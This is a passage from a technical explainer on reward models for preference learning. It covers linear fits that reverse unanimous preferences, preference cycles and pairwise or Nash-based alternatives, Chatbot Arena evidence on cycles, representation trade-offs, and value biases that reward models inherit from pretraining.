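| Loss on c against b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total loss | 1.68 | 1.34 |

The best-fitting vector points almost exactly along (1, 0) and ranks b above c. Answer a is far from the other two, so turning the vector towards (1, 0) widens the two large gaps between its score and theirs, which cuts the loss on those two comparisons by 0.40. Answers b and c are so close together that no vector of length 1 can separate their scores much. The loss on their comparison is about log 2, or 0.69, whichever one scores higher, and ranking them in the wrong order adds only 0.07.

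Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on length as a finite budget. Comparisons that point in common directions, or between answers that lie far apart, have more influence on how the fit uses it. The conflict disappears once the permitted length exceeds about 4.3. The comparisons with a are then already nearly certain, so further weight on them barely reduces the loss, and the best fit ranks c above b. With no limit, the loss approaches zero as the voter's own weights grow.

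Ge and colleagues' construction sets no explicit limit on the weights, but the disagreement between the two groups limits them. If two-thirds of people prefer a to b and one-third prefer b to a, the loss on that pair is lowest when a's reward exceeds b's by log 2, about 0.69. A large gap in either direction gives a high loss because it assigns a low probability to one group's preference. When the disputed pairs cover every direction in the feature space, they limit the whole weight vector, and a unanimous preference between two very similar answers has little effect on its direction.

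### More flexible rewards and more balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reward can still reverse a unanimous preference when the weighted sum is replaced by a polynomial of any fixed degree in the same features. In their construction, two-thirds of people care only about having more of the first feature, and the other third care only about having more of the second. The construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 answers for degree k, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10.

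All but one of these answers form a chain along which the first feature rises and the second falls faster. The negative of their sum therefore increases along the chain, matching the majority's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy place the answers so that this function gives exactly the scores with the lowest loss, and they include enough answers to rule out every other polynomial of the same degree. The remaining answer has slightly more of both features than the first answer in the chain. Everyone prefers it, but the fitted reward scores it lower because that reward falls as either feature rises.

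In this proof, the degree is fixed first, and the answers are then chosen to produce a reversal at that degree. For a given set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each one its own score, and the reversal would disappear. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed degree prevents reversals on every dataset, but a higher degree may still prevent them on a particular one.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. For every width of at least two, they find a finite bound on the parameters and a set of answers for which the best network reverses a unanimous preference. The number of answers in the construction grows with the cube of the width. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks on frozen features and for transformers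 of fixed size.

Changing the comparisons works better, at least in theory. The difference between two answers' feature vectors gives each comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions. For fitted weights of a given length, each voter's loss then depends only on the angle between those weights and the voter's own. Suppose the fitted weights score some unanimously preferred direction as bad. Tilting them towards that direction, without changing their length, reduces their angle to every voter's weights. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights can't have been optimal.

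Uniform directions and equal lengths both matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case with uniform directions but unequal lengths in which the reward still reverses a unanimous preference. In the one-voter example, equalising the lengths leaves c only about 0.0002 ahead of b, because two of the three comparisons still point roughly along (1, 0). Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling the differences inside the loss. Balancing directions is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

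Even ideal data don't guarantee majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable in this setting. If a share p of votes follows one direction and the rest follow another, majority consistency makes the reward switch completely from one direction to the other as p passes 50%. Many people would prefer a compromise that changes gradually with p.

### Measuring how far preferences are from linear

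These theorems don't establish how often reversals occur in practice. They concern cases with a few features and answers chosen by hand to make the fit fail, and the two answers in each reversed pair are nearly identical. Real reward models have thousands of features, which are usually learned. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Hollender and Kraiczy add that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, which is one reason they apply the requirement to a small number of principles.

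Nasipuri and colleagues offer a way to measure the problem on a given dataset. They let each answer's score depart from the linear reward by its own amount, the slack:

r(c) = w · φ(c) + s_c.

The method requires the winner of each unanimous or majority comparison to lead by at least a margin η, and keeps every weight between −1 and 1. If majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one. A linear program then minimizes the total slack, which is the total amount by which the answers' rewards depart from their weighted sums. For answers with feature values 0, 1 and 2, and a group that ranks them 1, 2, 0 from best to worst, the smallest total slack is 1.5η, with a weight of η/2 and a bonus of 1.5η for the answer at 1.

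For m answers, the total slack is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, because that much is enough to produce the whole ranking without using the features. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct datasets that need at least half that much. In these datasets, the answers are so close together that weights of at most 1 can't separate them by the required margin. Positive slack therefore doesn't prove that the preferences are non-linear, because a linear reward may still rank the answers correctly with smaller gaps.

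Slack also can't help score a new answer, because nobody has computed a bonus for it. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that adds a penalty when the linear part falls short of the margin on a comparison. A stronger penalty tends to produce fewer errors and more slack. The second program's total slack stays below (η + D√d) times the same rounded m²/4, where D is the greatest distance between compared answers and d is the number of features.

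They tested the programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation. In this data, groups of five people had each ranked four machine-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features from a general-purpose text encoder. The table gives the share of comparisons that the linear part alone put in the wrong order.

| Method | All comparisons | Unanimous | Other majority |
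|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in errors, which is the percentage-point drop from 17.51% to 1.39%. The relative reduction is about 92%. Most of the improvement came from majority preferences. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed only about one unanimous preference in 45, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those reversals came from the budget effect.

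The least-slack program needed a total slack of about 0.002 with a margin η of 0.00001. Slack scales with the margin, so the total is small partly because the margin is small. Ranking four statements by slack alone requires at most 4η, or 0.02 over 500 questions. The program used about a tenth of that, which suggests that the linear part accounts for most of the ordering.

The comparison favours the new programs in two ways. First, they optimise for something close to the error count in the table, while the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to match the share of people who prefer each answer. Second, Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same preferences they had used for fitting. Each fit has 768 weights to order four statements for each of 500 questions, so some of the agreement may come from fitting quirks of the sample, and the low error rates may not carry over to new questions.

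## One score per answer and the preferences no ranking can express

A reward model that gives each answer a single score can only express transitive preferences. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A network with richer features can rank answers in ways a linear reward cannot, but its preferences are still transitive because it also returns one number per answer.

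Replacing the logistic function doesn't help. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that, in each pair, the answer most people prefer gets the higher score. They prove that, if no pair is tied, scores can do this exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three answers, so three answers are enough to show the problem.

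### A cycle of three answers

Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

At odds of 2 to 1, each of these preferences has log odds of log 2, or about 0.69. Around the cycle the log odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The corresponding score differences sum to zero:

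(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is 0 for any choice of scores and cannot equal 2.08.

If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as either other pair, the best fit puts A 0.27 above B, with C halfway between. The model then ranks A above C, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A. The ranking can therefore change with how often each pair is compared, even when people's preferences stay the same.

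### When scores can match the log odds exactly

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general condition for a set of answers to one prompt, provided the comparisons link them all. Scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs. When the condition holds, one answer can be given a score of zero, and each other answer's score is the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from the first answer to it. Any chain between the two answers gives the same total.

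This condition is stricter than the absence of a majority cycle. In an earlier example, 73% of people preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. Scores can rank those answers correctly, but each preference has log odds of 1, so the sum around the cycle is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 rather than 0.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, describe how pairwise values like these split into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part at right angles to it. In the order AB, AC, BC, the log odds of the 73% example split into

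(1, 1, 1) = ⅔ (1, 2, 1) + ⅓ (1, −1, 1).

The first vector on the right describes three evenly spaced scores, and the second describes a pure cycle. The majorities would form a cycle only if the second coefficient were more than twice the first. The cyclic part has one dimension with three answers but 36 with ten, because ten answers have 45 log odds and only nine independent score gaps.

### What the fit converges to otherwise

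Training still settles on some scores when the cycle sums aren't zero. Xing proves that, when the log odds are close to zero, these are approximately the scores whose differences come closest to the log odds in squared error, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This weighted projection keeps the part of the log odds that score differences can express and discards the cyclic part. The squared error arises because, near an even split, the KL divergence between two choice probabilities is about one-eighth of the squared difference between their log odds.

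If labellers compare all pairs equally often, each answer's score is its average log odds against every answer in the set, counting zero for itself. Xing uses three answers with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The averages are 2ε/3 for A, 4ε/3 for B and −2ε for C, or 8ε/3, 10ε/3 and 0 when shifted to give C a score of zero. The fit therefore ranks B first, although most labellers prefer the answer with the higher true value in every pair, including A over B.

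The reversal also occurs when the log odds aren't tiny. The table gives the exact best fit for ε = 0.4.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first answer | Fitted score gap | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | −0.12 | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.98 | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 1.11 | 75% |

B comes first because it beats C so heavily. Its average win rate, which the fit matches, is 64%, while A's is 60%.

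Xing suggests that choices like these can arise when labellers notice some differences more easily than others. C's flaws might be obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. In this model, the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to another equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the labeller's attention to it, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. A nearly even split can therefore mean two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better but few labellers noticed.

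A model that reproduced all three majorities would rank A first in this example. But Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate value from attention and habit. A more flexible model can match the choices more closely without learning which answers are better.

### Models that compare two answers

The most direct way to represent a cycle is to use one network that takes the prompt and both answers and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. Such a pairwise preference model can assign any probability to any pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the model's target, the share of people who prefer one answer to the other, doesn't depend on which other pairs the labellers saw. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, comparing A with B twice as often would therefore no longer change the ranking of A and C.

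A reward model can rank 64 candidate answers with 64 scores, but a model that compares every pair has 2,016 pairs to evaluate. Swapping the two answers in a pair can also change the prediction, because language models process the first and second answer differently, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Developers shuffle the order in training, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

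Zhang and colleagues propose the General Preference Model, which reads each answer once, as an ordinary reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version, answer i has the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), and its log odds against answer j are

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

This product is skew-symmetric, so swapping i and j changes only its sign and the two orders always agree. It equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Each answer is therefore favored over any whose vector is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three vectors spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If each has a length of about 0.89, the log odds of each answer beating the next are log 2, which gives a probability of 2/3.

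The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where b is 1 for every answer, which reduces the formula to aᵢ − aⱼ, the difference between two scores. All the vectors then point into the same half of the plane, where no cycle can form.

Larger versions split a longer vector into pairs of entries, apply the same formula to each pair and add the results. With 2K entries, the model can reproduce any log odds among K answers. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with two to eight entries. They fixed each vector's length at 1 and used a small additional component to weight each pair of entries according to the prompt.

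The General Preference Model predicted 100% of preferences correctly in four cyclic datasets constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right, so no single score could have exceeded 67% on complete cycles. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The result shows that the model can learn cycles when they exist, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them.

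The average score on RewardBench, a public benchmark, rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one, using the best vector size for each. Each RewardBench prompt comes with one better and one worse answer, so the test contains no preference cycles, which a single score can't represent. The gains must have another cause, perhaps the extra outputs or the prompt-dependent weights.

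Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the General Preference Model and with Bradley-Terry reward models, and had GPT-4-turbo judge their answers against its own. In all 12 comparisons, the General Preference Model policies won against GPT-4-turbo more often than the Bradley-Terry policies did, but they also wrote longer answers each time, in one case 65% longer. When the benchmark adjusted for length, the Bradley-Terry policies did better in 10 of the 12.

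### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The two-entry model can't represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. The vectors of the answers it beats must all lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, which puts them in the same half of the plane, where they can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that four entries can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed number of entries there is a cycle for which the model can't also represent an overall winner.

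Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each answer both a score and a vector, and adds the two contributions:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The last term is again the skew-symmetric product, defined by the matrix W. Because the vectors have length 1, this term is bounded for a given prompt. A large enough score can therefore put one answer above all the others, whatever the preferences among those others.

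Huang and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, also built from UltraFeedback, in which one answer beats three others that form a cycle. Four answers make six pairs, three of which include the winner. A model that has learned only which answer wins gets those three right and guesses the other three, so its expected accuracy is 75%. Both kinds of model rose to about 75%, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% faster and finished with higher accuracy than a four-entry General Preference Model. The two-entry version failed to learn the cycle.

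The gains were much smaller on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four answers. None of these results come from constructed cycles.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Minor design choices mattered almost as much as the choice between the hybrid and Bradley-Terry. In one Llama version, removing the fixed vector length raised the average by 0.6 percentage points, while the hybrid led Bradley-Terry by 0.9 points.

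The separation is also imperfect. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero. Otherwise, part of the product becomes a difference between two single-answer scores, which expresses a ranking. In a trained Gemma model the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may carry some of the ranking. So the size of the vector part can't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

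### Training a policy without a ranking

With a cycle, it isn't obvious what a policy should aim for, because every answer loses to some other answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the highest-scoring answer with a policy that no other policy beats:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This describes a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can raise its win rate by changing alone. In the three-answer cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Any fixed answer ties with itself, wins two-thirds of the time against one rival and one-third against the other, so it wins half the time against this mixture.

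The paper argues that this also makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the population. In its example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three answers. One type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. The equilibrium gives two of the answers with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third with probability 1/3 − ε, so it changes smoothly with ε. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives one answer when ε is slightly positive and another when it is slightly negative.

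The KL penalty used in practice removes that jump. If ε is 0.01, the Bradley-Terry scores of the two answers differ by only about 0.02, so with a penalty of weight 1, the policy's odds between them would change by about 2%.

The equilibrium doesn't always preserve a mixture either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty or ties, if one answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy gives only that answer. In one of their examples, an answer that wins 53%, 52% and 51% of the time against three rivals becomes the only answer the policy gives, even though the rivals form a cycle.

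*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduces Nash-MD, an algorithm for approximating the equilibrium. The current policy generates one answer, and a mixture of the current and starting policies generates another. A pairwise model estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer. The algorithm subtracts one-half and a KL penalty from this probability and uses the result as the reward for training the current policy. The paper proves that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game for policies that store a separate probability for every answer.

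The researchers tested the method on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version, trained against an opponent that was mostly the current policy, beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained against itself won 48.9%, and one trained only to beat the starting policy won 14.8%. The researchers don't claim that Nash learning is better, because the RLHF policy relied on a reward model and the others on a preference model, and the two models may have differed in quality.

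### How common cycles are

Theory suggests that cycles should be everywhere once there are enough answers. Liu and colleagues assume that at least three labellers each draw a ranking of n answers independently from the same distribution. The distribution can be uniform, or it can follow a Luce model, in which a labeller fills first place, then second and so on, choosing among the remaining answers in proportion to fixed positive weights. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

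1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. It approaches 1 quickly as n grows. With only three answers and three labellers who rank them at random, the probability is 12/216, or about 6%.

Under Liu and colleagues' Luce model, a labeller ranks answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where the λs are the answers' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score, so a reward model could fit the population perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are very likely to fail to capture human preferences accurately, but the cycles behind that conclusion come from the small panel, whose random rankings are bound to conflict somewhere when there are many answers. The theorem also counts even one cycle among all n answers as a failure, so it doesn't show what share of comparisons a score would get wrong.

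Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He started with 57,477 votes and dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. He measured the cyclic share, the fraction of the weighted sum of squared log odds that the projection onto scores removes. The share is 100% for the 2/3 cycle, 31% for Xing's three-answer example and 11% for the 73% example.

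The cyclic share in the Arena votes was 4.2%. To find out how much of this was noise, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. The simulations had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 0.8% of them reached the observed share (p = 0.008). The best-fitting scores lost about 0.0034 bits per comparison in KL divergence, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise, compared with the 0.082 bits that equal scores lose on the 2/3 cycle.

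These votes are better evidence about cycles than a theorem about random rankings. They suggest that cycles exist but are weak, though the evidence is not conclusive. When ties counted as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and no individual triangle of models stood out. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which could create cycles that no single prompt has or hide cycles that some prompts do have.

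Evidence on language-model judges is thinner. PaLM 2's verdicts in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* contain a cycle of three policies, but each beats the next only about 51% of the time, which could easily be noise. Where the margins are larger, the verdicts can be very close to what scores would predict. A policy trained only against the starting policy beat it 94.3% of the time and lost to the RLHF policy 85.2% of the time. Adding the log odds of those two results predicts that the RLHF policy should beat the starting policy 99.0% of the time, which matches PaLM 2's verdicts. These win rates are averages over many summaries, so there could still be cycles among the summaries of a particular text.

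The usual ways of collecting preferences make cycles hard to find. A contractor's ranking of nine answers can't contain a cycle, and neither can a dataset with only one pair of answers per prompt. Finding cycles requires separate comparisons of at least three answers to the same prompt, with enough votes on each pair to tell a real majority from chance.

### Reasons to keep a single score

Some cycles may be errors that a reward model should not reproduce. Singh and Davidov note that researchers dispute how common intransitive preferences are. In some fields, analysts treat large inconsistencies as faults and either ask people to revise their comparisons or replace the data with the nearest consistent set.

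A perception experiment shows how a cyclic part can arise even when the right order is known. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The log odds of a correct choice grew with the true difference, but the slope varied from 0.45 for one person to 2.70 for another.

Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The least sensitive of these people compares A with B and A with C, and the most sensitive compares B with C. The log odds are 0.45 for A over B, 0.90 for A over C and 2.70 for B over C. The cycle sum is 0.45 + 2.70 − 0.90 = 2.25, although both people rank the answers the same way. A model that reproduced this cyclic part would only be recording who judged which pair. One score per answer cannot represent the cyclic part, but it still affects the fitted scores. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts B slightly ahead of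 A, even though both people prefer A.

A ranking is also easier to optimise. A reward model can score each answer separately, and there is always a highest score. In Nash learning, the target changes with the opponent, and standard methods for such games may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Nash-MD's convergence guarantee doesn't extend to the neural networks that developers train.

Giving each answer a single score also makes a reward model easier to audit. A developer can sort a thousand answers by score and read the top and bottom of the list to see what kinds of answers the model scores highly and poorly. If the model's preferences contain cycles, the answers can't be sorted this way, and the developer has to work from pairwise comparisons, of which there are 499,500 for a thousand answers.

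If the Arena figures are typical, a single score loses little accuracy on average. But a small average loss can still include a wrong ranking. With ε = 0.08, the three-answer example loses about 0.0032 bits per comparison, slightly less than the uncorrected Arena figure, yet B still comes first. Its lead over A is only about 0.05. With a KL penalty of weight 1, that lead would raise a policy's odds of choosing B over A by about 5%, but with a weight of 0.01 it would multiply them by about 200.

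## The learned representation beneath the score

In the cycles described above, the reward model could at least give each answer its own score. It can do this only if the body of its network maps the answers to different vectors. Two answers with the same vector get the same score, so the model predicts an even split between them even if everyone prefers the same answer.

### What a linear head can read

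A linear head can fail to express a preference even when the body gives each case a different vector. Suppose people want answers in the language of the question, and the body outputs two features: q is 1 for a French question and 0 for an English one, and a is 1 for a French answer and 0 for an English one. All four combinations have different vectors. The head computes w₁q + w₂a, but w₁q is the same for every answer to a given question, so only w₂ affects the comparison. To favor the matching answer, w₂ must be negative for English questions and positive for French ones. If half the questions are in each language and people prefer the matching answer equally strongly in both, the best w₂ is 0 and the model predicts an even split every time.

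A head with a hidden layer could compute from q and a whether the languages match. In most reward models, the body computes this instead. If the body outputs a third feature that is 1 when the languages match, a linear head needs only a positive weight on that feature to favor matching languages.

A linear head also can't give very different scores to two answers with nearly identical vectors unless its weight vector w is long. The gap between the scores can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the answers' vectors. If w has length 1 and the vectors are 0.01 apart, the model can't give either answer more than a 50.25% chance of being preferred. A 90% chance requires a gap of about 2.2, so w would need a length of at least about 220.

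Much of the information a linear head can use is already in the body before preference training. Huo and colleagues froze the bodies of various models and trained linear classifiers on their last-token vectors to recognise six qualities, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier version of the test, with two labels per quality, classifiers using vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 75.2%. Those using vectors from two reward models built on Llama 3.1 averaged 77.9% and 79.6%. With the better of the two reward models, accuracy on harmlessness was 90.9%, up from 80.4%, and accuracy on correctness was 72.6%, up from 69.4%.

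These averages probably overstate how much information the vectors contain. Five models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers give nearly every answer the more common label. Each classifier is also trained to find the best direction for one quality, whereas a reward model's head has a single direction, so its score may not reflect a quality that the body represents well.

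### Lost distinctions and conflicting ones

It might seem that a reward model can only gain from a body that distinguishes more answers. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart show that finer distinctions also bring conflicts to light. They start from the excess loss, which is the difference between the reward model's average loss and that of a predictor that knows exactly what share of people choose each answer. They split it into two parts:

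excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ q)].

For a given pair of answers, p is the share of people who choose the first, q is the share the reward model predicts, and p̃ is the average of p over all pairs with the same two vectors. The first term, the embedding loss, is the loss from distinctions that the body discards. The second, the agreement cost, arises when the scores can't match p̃. The split is exact because p̃ and q are constant across pairs with the same vectors, so averaging over those pairs turns p into p̃ in the second term.

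Their example uses the earlier two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Answers A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. Suppose labellers compare each pair equally often.

If the body outputs only the first feature, A and C have the same vector and must get the same score, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so answers with their shared vector beat B half the time on average. Every p̃ is therefore 1/2. The embedding loss is 0.082 bits per comparison, which is the loss from giving all three answers equal scores on this cycle. The agreement cost is zero because equal scores reproduce every p̃ exactly.

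If the body outputs both features, each answer has its own vector and the embedding loss is zero. But no scores can match cyclic preferences, so the best fit again gives all three answers the same score. The predictions and the total loss of 0.082 bits are therefore the same as with one feature, but all of the loss is now agreement loss.

Agreement cost can also arise when people's preferences don't conflict. In the French and English example, every combination has its own vector and there are no cycles, but the linear head still predicts an even split. If 90% of people prefer the matching language, the agreement cost is 0.53 bits per comparison, more than six times that of the cycle. A better head or better features would remove it, but no scores can remove the agreement cost of a cycle.

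### Whether fewer features can be better

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation and on three real datasets, Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). The simulation had several types of annotators, whose pooled preferences were partly cyclic. Each item had a binary code, and the model received only the first d digits. The features for the real datasets came from two pretrained sentence encoders.

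The researchers fitted one score to each group of items with the same features. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss. A head can ignore a feature, so any scores available with ten features are still available with eleven. If the measured total rises, the cause must lie in how the researchers obtained or measured the scores. They fitted the explicit rewards by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the best fit. In the DPO version, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so they never refitted the rewards to suit the features.

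The paper's main theorem doesn't establish a best number of features either. It gives a lower bound on the excess loss, and the loss doesn't have to rise when the bound does. The theorem also covers only scores that never predict a more lopsided split than p̃. The best Bradley-Terry fit can break this condition. In the earlier example where 73% of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the best fit predicts that 80% prefer A to C.

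Even if a coarser body lowered the loss in practice, it wouldn't necessarily produce better judgements. A body that gave every answer the same vector would leave the head no conflicting preferences to fit, but the reward model would be useless because it would score every answer the same. Or suppose labellers disagree about programs with subtle bugs. If the body can't distinguish these programs from working ones, the head doesn't have to fit that disagreement, but training a policy on the scores won't favour working programs over buggy ones.

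Developers usually train the body and head together. Dong and colleagues studied a version of this in which the data shifts towards high-scoring answers after each round of training. They prove that neither the information lost by the body nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, so joint training may not find a good balance by itself in this setting. They also prove that the process can settle only where all the remaining answers have the same score. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss rose. These results don't show that joint training fails for ordinary reward models, which are trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

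### Merged answers in large models

Large language models rarely represent two different answers with exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, give different inputs different last-token vectors with probability 1.

The proof relies on these vectors being very smooth (real-analytic) functions of the network's parameters. For any two inputs, either every parameter setting gives them the same vector, or the settings that do so have zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that gives them different vectors. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore avoid collisions, where two inputs share a vector, with probability 1, and gradient descent does not introduce any. The researchers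 found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models.

If a reward model's body has this property, its embedding loss is zero and all of its excess loss is agreement cost.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only by a repeated last token get closer and closer vectors as they grow longer, until the difference is too small for the computer to represent. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of a LLaMA model often place similar tokens in overlapping regions.

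In a large reward model, two answers are more likely to have nearly identical vectors than identical ones. This limits how differently the model can score them, but training can loosen the limit by moving the vectors apart or lengthening w, as long as rounding doesn't erase the difference between the vectors.

### How a starting point survives training

A reward model's body usually comes from a language model already trained on vast amounts of text. Training on human comparisons changes the body but may leave many of the language model's biases in place.

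The word-count reward an + bn² shows how this can happen. When labellers compared only answers of 100 and 200 words, gradient descent from zero weights produced a reward that predicts 83% of people will prefer 300 words to 200. When gradient descent started from a = 3 and b = −1 instead, it ended at a = 3.1 and b = −0.7, and the resulting reward predicts 40%. Both rewards fit the comparisons exactly, and their predictions for longer answers differ only because training started from different weights.

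### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues studied the values that reward models encode. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 each scored about 128,000.

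Two of the models came from the same developer, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

Some of the patterns suggest that pretraining influences the scores. More common words tended to score higher, even though the comparisons are supposed to teach the model about quality, not word frequency. After adjustment for how positive or negative each word was, this effect remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for a "worst thing" prompt.

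Other biases probably come from the preference data. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in answers that labellers reject as unsafe.

The search did not establish how much the base model mattered. Models with the same base had more similar rankings, but so did models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard, and leaderboard position was by far the stronger predictor. The two explanations are hard to separate because the top three models on the leaderboard were all large Gemma models.

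### Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the base model more directly. They measured how ten leading reward models ranked words from a dictionary validated by psychologists, using 54 variations of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The dictionary separates agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), from communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

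On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten also included more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

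The same difference appears in the language models themselves. In a comparison of the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary, Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the original pretrained versions, so the difference existed before any reward model training.

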